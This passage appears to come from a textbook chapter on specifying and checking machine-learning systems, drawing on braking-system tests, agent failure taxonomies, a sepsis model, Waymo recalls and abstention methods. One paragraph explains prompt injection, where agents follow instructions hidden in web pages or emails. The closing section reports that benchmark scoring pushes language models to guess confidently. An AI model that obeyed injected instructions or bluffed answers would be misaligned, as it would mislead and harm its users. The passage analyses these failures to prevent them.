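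Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on their simulated braking system, which used a ready-made detector trained on ordinary photographs. In 25 baseline runs, it detected both adults and children unreliably. They then changed one or two factors at a time:

- Size: the system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, while its detection of adults was fairly stable.
- Distance and direction: in 15 runs of each combination for each type of pedestrian, it failed at short distances, once with an adult, possibly because of a cluttered background.
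- Clothing: in 15 runs each, it usually detected adults but braked late for at least one in bright clothes. It remained unreliable with children.
- Fog: in five runs each, it missed the children every time and sometimes detected adults late.

They tried five remedies:

| What they changed | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A larger version of the detector | Its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but it still braked late at short distances |
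| Data | Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Data | Brief retraining with 50 labelled examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| System | Gentle braking from 30% confidence, rising to full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs; the car always stopped for adults in bright clothes |
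| Requirement | Stated limits on visibility, processing time and confidence, and a graded promise about braking | A clearer account of what the system guarantees |

The graded braking left the detector unchanged. The detector often registered a child with low confidence, and the original controller did not act on those detections. But gentle braking at 30% confidence should also make the car slow down for more things that are not people. An earlier change to the model and its thresholds had reduced missed children but increased unnecessary braking, and Bennaceur and colleagues report no count of unnecessary braking for the graded remedy. A team with SMIRK's hazard table would want that count before accepting the change, although unnecessary braking is presumably less dangerous when it is gentle than when it is at full power.

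The samples are also small. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 23%, at 95% confidence. If the repeat test in fog again used five runs with children, a perfect result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The 1,000 extra examples came from the same simulator as the tests, and the 0% was measured in the scenarios that had prompted the extra training. The result shows that the developers repaired the failures they had found, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would behave around children on a real street.

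Something other than processing time probably caused the larger detector's late braking. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute it to processing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds per image, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

They also acknowledge that they sorted the failures by hand, involved no outside stakeholders, and did not compare REAL with another way of working. The experiments show how a failed test can lead to a named obstacle and then to a decision about what to change, but they can't show that teams who use REAL build safer systems than teams who only test and retrain.

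### Failures of language models and agents

Lists of AI failures have long included more than wrong predictions. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji et al., 2022) argued that debates about AI ethics too often assumed that the systems worked. It sorted failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems after release, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product could do. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would miss impossible tasks, because it examines the components of a system and not whether any system could do the job.

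Language models can also fail in ways that users can see in the text. A model may invent a source, guess when it should report that it has no answer, refuse a harmless request, or answer the same question differently each time. In agents, which are language models that plan and act through other software, errors can also affect actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an invented fact can become an incorrect command to another program and then influence later steps.

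Researchers have produced many taxonomies of these failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found more than 60 named categories in 27 papers and merged them into six. One of the best-known taxonomies is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for teams of agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises MAST's results from more than 200 records of agents at work. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: specification problems (42%), agents working at cross purposes (37%) and inadequate checking of the result (21%).

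Such percentages show how the failures in one collection divide between the groups, not how often an agent fails, so a specification writer should not use them as expected failure rates. They also depend on the labelling rules, so two teams using different rules could report different percentages for the same records. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that in MAST, a language model labels each record and may assign several failure modes to it. Under the labelling instructions in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each failure gets exactly one broad category, or none if nothing fits.

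Most of the schemes help engineers find what to repair. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by whether they arise in the agent's reasoning, in the order and ending of its steps, or in its actions. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on 397 failures from the literature and 1,196 from GitHub, and labels each by source, type, stage of work and ability involved. These labels mostly belong under the entry's cause. A customer sees only a wrong booking, not the "reasoning failure" behind it, so the entry's visible form has to describe the booking.

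Some of the 2026 work helps with the other fields. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) helps with the trigger and the response by listing six common kinds of failure with their symptoms, ways to detect them and remedies. *UniACE* (2026) helps with who can notice by separating bad decisions from failures of execution. Ordinary software can detect most execution failures, such as a task that runs out of time, but UniACE uses a language model to read the whole record of the task and classify a bad decision. For the consequence, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates severity by the scope of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the problem before harm occurred. The ratings are only the authors' judgements, but reversibility is a useful addition for agents that delete files or send money.

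SMIRK's developers could leave deliberate attacks out of their analysis, but developers of agents usually can't. An agent reads web pages and emails written by strangers and may follow instructions hidden in them, which is known as prompt injection. A similar failure can also happen by accident. Kaestner's slides include a news report that a television broadcast had caused Amazon's Alexa devices to order dollhouses. The devices had apparently recognized the words correctly, but their owners hadn't spoken them.

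Remedies can also create new failure modes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent try again when another program returns an error. That is sensible for a search but risky for a payment. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, one entry might be:

- Trigger: the bank makes a payment, but its confirmation does not reach the agent.
- Visible form: the agent sends the payment again, and the supplier receives it twice.
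- Who can notice: the supplier, or anyone who compares the bank statement with the invoices. The agent's own log shows only an error followed by a success.
- Consequence: the company is short of the money until the supplier returns it, and may never get it back.
- Tolerated rate: at most one duplicate payment in 100,000 invoices.
- Required response: before trying again, the agent checks whether the bank has already paid that invoice number. If it cannot find out, it passes the invoice to a person.

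Testers would need to run about 300,000 invoices without a duplicate payment to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. It would be easier to have ordinary software block any second payment for the same invoice number, whatever the agent does. Testers can then trigger the failure by withholding the bank's confirmation, and programmers can check the blocking rule by reading its code.

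## Stating the conditions in which the system is meant to work

A list of failures usually includes some that happened in situations the builders never meant the system to handle, such as an automatic brake failing to detect a pedestrian in thick fog. To separate these from real violations, the specification needs an operating domain, the set of conditions in which the builders intend the system to work. In the relation D, S ⊨ R, the operating domain is the part of D that limits where, when and for whom the builders promise R.

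A full statement has five parts:

- **Surroundings:** the places, times, weather or institutions in which people will use the system.
- **Inputs and equipment:** the sensors, measurements or files the system needs, and the state they must be in.
- **People:** those the system's output affects, and those who operate it.
- **Task:** the decision or action that the output serves.
- **Excluded uses:** things people are likely to try that the builders do not support, with the reason.

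Anything the first four parts leave out is already outside the domain, but the fifth part is included because people will try some of those things anyway.

Car engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, and they have ready-made lists of what to consider. SMIRK's developers used a taxonomy from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It has six main headings: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. With such a list, writers are less likely to forget the road surface or the angle of the sun. But most of the list covers surroundings, so writers have to consider people and the task separately.

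### SMIRK's country road

Borg and colleagues deliberately chose ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case. Sorted into the five parts, their conditions are:

| Part | SMIRK's conditions |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | A single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, among open green fields; clear daytime weather with the sun overhead; no other traffic |
| Inputs and equipment | One forward-facing camera and a radar, with no dirt on the sensors; headlights off; a speed of at most 70 km/h |
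| People | At most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h |
| Task | Emergency braking to assist a driver who is still in charge |
| Excluded uses | Any real vehicle; people sitting or lying on the road; deliberate attacks |

The entries in the last row come from three different places in the document. The exclusion of people sitting or lying down is the easiest to miss. One robustness requirement is to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their upright pose", and the fact that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road appears only in the explanation underneath. The published summary of the operating domain doesn't mention posture, so someone who read only that summary would reasonably assume that a person who had collapsed on the road was covered as a stationary pedestrian. Such a person can't get out of the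 way and needs the car to stop. A prototype may have good reason to leave them out, but the exclusion belongs in the domain statement, where a driver or a safety assessor would look for it.

The document is also inconsistent about which objects can be on the road. The domain allows only a pedestrian, but the data specification also allows boxes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders. If only a pedestrian could be on the road, ghost braking for other objects could never happen inside the domain, and the requirement against it would be unnecessary.

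Borg and colleagues concluded that the pedestrians in the domain were men and women in casual or business clothes, young boys, and male road workers, because those were the figures in the simulator's catalogue. The catalogue has no girls and no female road workers. It would have been better to start with who walks along country roads and then record which of them the simulator could not show. The data specification therefore excludes girls from the domain, while the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance includes them.

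### Finding a boundary by slicing the test data

Builders choose some boundaries in advance and discover others by testing the system on slices of the test data. A slice is all the data that shares some condition, such as images of children or images taken from more than 80 metres away. Testers calculate the same measure for each slice and look for where it crosses the limit. SMIRK's component, for example, missed the child in 24% of images beyond 80 metres, so a boundary at 80 metres makes sense.

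This works well for one or two conditions at a time, but failures often need several together, such as a small person in dark clothes at dusk. Six factors (say light, weather, distance, clothing, speed and direction) at four levels each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Showing that a miss rate is below 7% takes at least 42 independent cases, so showing this for every combination would take 172,032 cases. For a limit of 0.1%, it would take more than 12 million.

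With so many small slices, some will also give misleading results by chance. If a component missed 1% of pedestrians in every combination, well within the 7% limit, about a third of the 42-case slices would still contain at least one miss. Testers who required no misses would wrongly mark about 1,400 combinations as doubtful.

SMIRK's developers met this problem even on their empty road. They moved each of eight figures through the same 616 scripted scenes, which made 4,928 scenes, all on one kind of road in one kind of weather. Covering four kinds of weather and four kinds of light would have raised the number to 78,848.

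Testers can save a lot of work by covering every pair of levels instead of every combination. For six factors with four levels each, about 20 well-chosen scenes are enough for this, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. An automatic search like REAL's, which found that its braking system had trouble with children and fog, can look for such failures, but it can't show that untried combinations are safe.

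Whatever the method, part of the domain has to be assumed safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so safety depends on the system responding to a situation that falls between known ones with a response that falls between the known responses. Some learning methods make that hard to ensure. Testers may also divide the data by the wrong factors. The report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A tester who divided the pictures by the animal's size or colour could easily have missed this.

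### Tested and good, tested and bad, untested

Slicing therefore leaves three regions, and a specification should record all of them. For SMIRK's recognition component, they include:

- **Tested and good:** the woman in business clothes, walking or running in clear daylight within 80 metres.
- **Tested and bad:** people partly outside the camera's view, the construction worker within 50 metres, and the child beyond 80 metres.
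- **Untested:** girls, female road workers, and people standing still.

The last item is surprising because SMIRK's domain explicitly includes people standing still, and one of the data requirements is to include images of them. But in every scripted scene that supplied the images, the pedestrian moves at one to four metres per second. The component may well recognise people standing still, since they look much like people walking, but the image tests provide no direct evidence that it does.

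If a document doesn't say which conditions are untested, some readers will assume that the system works in them, and others that the builders tried it there and it failed. After a known failure, the builders can repair the system or exclude the condition, and a later team knows what to retest after an improvement. If nobody has tested a condition, someone needs to test it, and until then the system should not operate there if a mistake could hurt someone.

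Because nobody can list every untested condition, it is enough to list the conditions testers tried, state that all others are untested, and name the untested ones users are most likely to meet.

### Boundaries that someone can observe

A limit on operating conditions protects people only if someone or something can tell when the system is about to exceed it. SMIRK's speed limit is easy to check because the car measures its own speed. The limit of one pedestrian is harder to check, because noticing a second person requires a reliable pedestrian detector, and the limit exists partly because the detector has not been shown to handle two. The exclusion of people lying down is harder still, because the car would have to recognise a person lying down to know that it was outside its limits, and it should not be relied on to do that.

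The National Academies discuss a device that checks whether a system is inside its domain and prevents it from operating if it isn't. A satellite receiver can detect whether a car is on a motorway, but a check for fog may need a camera and a learned model, which makes mistakes of its own. The Academies add that in an open world, such as a public road, a system will encounter new kinds of objects even when every stated condition holds.

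When the true boundary is hard to observe, writers can often replace it with a stricter one that is easy to observe. For example, "not where there are two or more pedestrians" could become "not inside the built-up areas marked on the map". This would keep the car out of many places it could have handled, but the car could use the map to detect the areas it must avoid.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

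Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues evaluated this first version in 2021, using 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations,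 12% of which involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gives two reasons why Epic's tool was less accurate than the company claimed. Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills, which hospitals and departments write differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a more clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's analysis answered a less useful question, but he did not think it was wrong.

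The missing condition therefore concerned the task. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic defended the model as a way to find patients whom staff might otherwise miss. But a model can predict well which cases clinicians are about to recognise and still be poor at finding the ones they overlook. In the Michigan data, Epic's model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all patients with sepsis.

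The first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which covers nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the range of results for the first version in earlier outside evaluations as 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, a range too wide for any single figure to describe.

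Epic released a revised version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, and it beat the first version at every site. But Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is not yet available. The results therefore exclude patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The study set its cut-offs so that the model would find 60% of the remaining cases. The last column below converts that 60% to a share of all sepsis cases.

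| Health system | AUROC | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all sepsis cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20.0% | 48% |

The blood-count rule is a good boundary in one respect, because the software can check whether the result has arrived. The exclusions also matter less than they seem to. The study's definition of sepsis depends on staff taking cultures and giving antibiotics, so they probably already suspected an infection in many of the excluded patients. Still, the model would find fewer than 60% of a hospital's sepsis cases, and the size of the shortfall would depend on the speed of the hospital's laboratory.

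Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised version silently at another hospital group, so that its scores could not influence treatment. The AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters. It was 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department but only 0.75 for those admitted from there to the hospital. The overall figure is high largely because many patients were well enough to go home, and they are easy to tell apart from the seriously ill.

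That subset can't serve as a boundary, because when the score first appears nobody knows whether the patient will be admitted, but the patient's current location can. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall AUROC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used, so a domain statement has to name the definition.

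For the revised version, such a statement might run:

*The model is for adults in emergency departments and on ordinary wards, in hospitals that have tuned it on their own records and checked the results. It prompts staff to examine a patient for sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria. During the first hour, staff shall disregard its scores unless a complete blood count is available. It separates patients less well in intensive care. Its performance without local tuning is untested. Staff shall not treat a low score as a reason to delay treatment.*

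Wong and colleagues note the gap behind the fifth sentence. All four of their health systems had tuned the model, so they could not comment on how it performs without tuning.

### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

A driver using SMIRK or a doctor using a hospital's system can step in when the system is outside the conditions it was designed for. A driverless taxi has no driver to step in, so its operator has to decide where the taxi may go and what situations it must handle there.

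In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars slowed or stopped for such a bus but then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users, they sometimes classified themselves as blocking the school bus and moved out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It had installed a fix in all the vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

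Waymo doesn't discuss in its report whether a stopped school bus was outside the operating domain or inside it and mishandled, but the evidence clearly points to the second. The cars were built to respond to school buses and did stop for them at first. The fix changed what the software prioritized, and the cars kept driving in the same places. The conditions were also common, since school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day.

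On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on a dry road in clear daylight. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. Because a person made the decisive mistake, the operating domain of a driverless service should also cover its remote staff, including what they must be able to see before they answer.

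In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, states that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because someone has to notice a violation and issue the citation.

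Waymo could also have narrowed the domain. It had been asked, in a letter citing the 19 incidents, to stop driving when children commonly travel to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked whether it would. This limit would have been easy to follow with a clock and a school calendar, and it would have protected children even before anyone understood the fault.

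Waymo did restrict its cars in two later cases. On 20 April 2026, one of them detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" the same day, using weather controls and its maps to exclude conditions with a raised risk of floods on faster roads. That spring, its cars also entered construction zones on freeways, partly because the software did not always recognise the zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had updated the software, and began to lift the restriction on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company could not depend on the car to avoid the danger in either case, so it set wider limits based on the weather, the map and the type of road, which it could observe.

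### When a narrow domain becomes an excuse

A developer can improve almost any result by excluding the hard cases. SMIRK's component missed about 3.4% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If its developers had declared road workers to be outside the domain, the figure would have fallen below 0.6% without any change to the software, but road workers would have been in just as much danger. A maker can also use exclusions to shift blame. If its manual rules out dirty sensors, it can hold the driver responsible for a crash caused by mud the driver could not have seen.

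Epic's response to the 2021 evaluation raises the same worry. The company said that each health system must set its own cut-off to balance missed cases against false alarms. This is partly reasonable, because a hospital knows how many alerts its staff can handle. In the 2026 evaluation, the cut-off needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a cut-off copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong. But Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Making the hospital responsible for the cut-off protects patients only if the hospital has the data and staff to choose it well.

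Dropping domain statements would not solve this, because the hard cases would remain and readers would have even less idea where they were. Writers can make a narrow domain much harder to abuse by stating what share of real cases falls outside it, reporting the result for all cases beside the result for those inside, as in the sepsis table, and naming a person or device to deal with each exclusion that people are likely to run into. That person or device must be able to notice the exclusion in time. With SMIRK, only the driver can respond to a person lying on the road, and somebody has to tell the driver so. The safety standard that SMIRK's developers followed supports this, since it covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as correct use.

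The last thing to add is a date or a test result that will prompt a review of the exclusion. Waymo described its flood restriction as an interim remedy and promised a final one. NHTSA also treated the restriction as interim and told the company to describe the recall remedy. The top-level requirement was still that passengers need a car that doesn't drive into deep water. Keeping the cars away from likely floods only reduced how often they would have to meet that requirement.

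### Models that people use for almost anything

The five parts are hard to fill in for a general-purpose language model. It accepts nearly any text, and its users choose the task after the developer has released it. One person may ask it to translate a recipe, and the next may ask it to check an employment contract. It has no fixed population or setting, and nobody could list all the possible inputs.

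Slices also help less because small differences between requests can matter. Kelly and colleagues' tests showed that a failure on one version of a question was little help in predicting which other versions would fail, though broad weaknesses, such as trouble with questions about pictures, were clearer. A user could act on a warning about pictures, but not on one that some unpredictable wordings will fail.

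Developers therefore publish other kinds of statement, which typically cover the types of input a model accepts, the date its training data ends, forbidden uses, and scores on selected tests. Some also publish an account of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. These are useful, but they don't define an operating domain. Lists of forbidden uses mostly concern harm, such as writing malware, so they don't help an accountant who wants to know whether the model can add a column of figures. A behaviour document may require the model to indicate when it is unsure, without identifying which questions will make it unsure. Test scores come closest to defining an operating domain, but they cover only a few areas, and far more remain untested.

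A company that builds a product on such a model is better placed to state these conditions, because it has chosen the task. For the assistant that reads totals from receipts, the company could specify that customers will photograph one English-language receipt at a time to claim expenses, and that the receipt may be printed, handwritten or creased. Receipts in other languages would be untested, and the app could exclude them by asking customers to choose the language before they send the photograph. Receipts with faded ink would be harder to exclude, because the app would have to judge whether the total is legible using the same photograph that the model may misread.

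## Detecting in use when an output should not be trusted

A limit such as "legible receipts only" protects people only if something applies it to each receipt. After the receipt assistant reads a total, a check running alongside it must determine whether the reading is good enough to use, then either let it through or withhold it. Withholding an answer, or passing the case to someone else, is called abstention.

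### The reject option

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derives a rule for when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and a smaller amount *d* for declining, the machine should decline whenever its probability of being wrong is greater than *d*. Provided the machine estimates that probability correctly, no other rule gives fewer mistakes for the same number of declined cases.

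Two figures describe the result:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

error rate among answered cases = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 receipts and attaches a confidence to each total: 99% for 500, 95% for 300, 80% for 100 and 50% for the last 100. If these confidences are accurate, it gets 5, 15, 20 and 50 totals wrong in these groups, respectively. The team then chooses a cut-off, the lowest confidence at which the assistant reports a total.

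| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong totals reported | Error rate among answered | Right totals withheld | Score if an error costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 90 | 9.0% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 50 | 500 |
| 95% | 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 130 | 600 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 415 | 450 |

Raising the cut-off from 95% to 99% withholds 15 more wrong totals but also 285 more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong total does.

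Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put Chow's rule in a form that people can write into an instruction. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 and 0.9 means 9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) In the last column of the table, where the penalty is 9, the score is highest when the assistant reports the totals it is 95% sure of and withholds those at 80%, which matches the formula.

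A team can also set the cut-off by how much harm an error does. If one wrong total undoes the benefit of four right ones, the penalty is 4 and the cut-off should be 4/(1 + 4), or 80%.

### Calibrated confidence

The simplest check is to compare the model's confidence with the cut-off. For the formula to hold, the confidence has to be calibrated, so that, for example, outputs with a confidence of 95% are right 95% of the time. Testers can check this by grouping test cases by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with the share of its outputs that are right. If the two differ, engineers can use cases not used in training to fit a correction, which might turn a raw score of 0.95 into 0.88.

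This check converts the model's score into a probability that the output is right. It can fail unnoticed because calibration is an average. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident in 1,000 totals, 800 from printed receipts and 200 from handwritten ones. If it gets 8 of the printed totals and 42 of the handwritten ones wrong, it is calibrated overall but misreads 21% of the handwritten ones. Calibration can also be useless for choosing between outputs. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 90%, it is calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its right outputs from its wrong ones.

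Some developers avoid calibrating a score as a probability by choosing a cut-off based on the results it gives. SMIRK's developers did this for their detector. Such a cut-off is justified only for the data used to choose it, and SMIRK's detector gave more false positives on new images.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, needs no calibrated scores. Instead of one answer with a confidence, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a 90% guarantee, a common version works like this:

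1. Take 99 labelled cases that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, calculate how badly the model's output fitted the right answer, for instance 1 minus its confidence in that answer.
3. Sort these 99 misfit scores and note the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose misfit score is no higher than that.

If the new case is the same sort as the other 99, the misfit score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the order. In 90 of those places, the score is low enough for the right answer to make the list. This holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be long. A system can report an answer when the list contains only one and abstain otherwise.

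Here, "the same sort of case" means that the cases are exchangeable, so every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Consecutive images from a moving car are not exchangeable, because each looks much like the one before. Receipts from a new country are also not exchangeable with last year's receipts. The guarantee does not hold in such cases, and the method's output does not show that it has failed.

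Even when the assumption holds, the 90% applies to all cases together. Statisticians call this figure "coverage", which can be mistaken for the share of cases answered. Suppose the assistant produces lists for 1,000 receipts, and 600 of the lists contain a single total, which it reports. About 100 of the 1,000 lists may omit the right total. If all 100 are among the 600, one in six reported totals is wrong. A requirement that uses conformal prediction therefore needs a separate limit on errors among the answers people receive.

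### Unfamiliar inputs and SMIRK's safety cage

A third kind of check ignores the answer and asks whether the input resembles what the model has learned from. It takes the input and returns a score for how unusual it is. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images works this way. Together with some hand-written rules, it forms what Borg and colleagues call a safety cage. The cage starts work only once the detector has found a pedestrian on collision course, and then runs through three steps:

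1. The anomaly detector examines that part of the image and decides whether it is unfamiliar.
2. The hand-written rules test whether the detection is physically possible.
3. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

SMIRK's anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress images and rebuild them. Compression removes about 97% of the data, so the network can rebuild an image well only if it resembles the training images. The software rejects an image if the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds 0.004.

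The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. That version showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a basic shape on the road changed too little of the image to stand out. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object. Stretching the contents of the detector's box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. The cropped version is much better at detecting strange objects, but its input includes little of the surroundings, so a product for real roads would probably need both versions.

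The cage looks excellent when treated as a reject option. On the verification data, the detector reported a pedestrian within 80 metres in 152,306 images, and the cage let through 149,237 of these reports, a coverage of 98%. False positives fell from 330 to 23, which cut the error rate among the reports from 0.22% to 0.015%.

The check looks much worse judged by the 3,069 reports it withheld, because 2,762 of them were correct detections of a person, mostly the construction worker. About half of the other 307 were of pyramids and the rest were badly fitting boxes around children, so only about one in twenty of the withheld reports would have led to ghost braking. That share would be higher on a road where the radar mostly reported objects. But the comparison shows why a specification's criteria for a check can't cover only the outputs it lets through.

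Such checks fail because they detect unfamiliar inputs, not wrong outputs. The detector recognised the construction worker even though he was unfamiliar, and it can also misread a familiar-looking image. The cage comes after the detector, so it can cancel braking but cannot start it. If the detector misses an unfamiliar person, no check runs.

Borg and colleagues set the 0.004 threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly equalled the number of true outliers. The outliers were cylinders, which probably appeared in about 64 of the 27,843 images. This is a reasonable starting point, but it does not account for whether rejecting a person is worse than accepting a cylinder. The result is also based on only one kind of object and on pedestrians in ordinary clothes.

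### Uncertainty wrappers

SMIRK's anomaly detector gives the same verdict for a traffic cone and an oddly dressed person. Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach proposed a more informative kind of check in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). They leave the model as it is and surround it with software that estimates three sources of error separately:

- **Model error:** mistakes that remain even when the input is good and the system is in its proper surroundings.
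- **Input quality:** extra mistakes from conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens.
- **Use outside scope:** the chance that the system is somewhere its developers never tested it.

The wrapper takes the model's output and other measurements, such as a rain sensor reading or the car's position. It uses test results to divide the conditions into groups with similar error rates, based on simple questions such as "Is it dark?" and "Is it raining?". Each group gets an upper limit on its error rate at a stated level of statistical confidence. A separate part estimates how likely the system is to be within scope. For example, if the model is wrong in at most 4% of cases on dark, wet roads and there is a 99% chance that the car is within scope, the probability that the output is right is at least 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95%.

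Because the sources are separate, the system can respond to each one differently. It could clean a dirty lens, slow down in the rain and hand over control when it is outside its scope. Engineers can also read the questions that define each group, which they can't do with an autoencoder.

The wrapper fails when it does not measure a condition that matters. If it did not measure clothing, the construction worker would be grouped with everyone else in clear daylight, and the group's low error rate would hide the component's poor performance on him. Each group also needs enough independent test cases, and the number of groups multiplies with each added condition, as it does whenever test data is divided finely.

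### Why language models guess

In November 2025, researchers asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each confidently gave a different wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn from millions of examples, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only this stage will invent at least a fifth of birthdays, even if every date in the text is correct.

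Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else has no penalty for errors, so the threshold t is zero and any guess is better than "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests that the 2025 paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave little. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to keep the versions that guess. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

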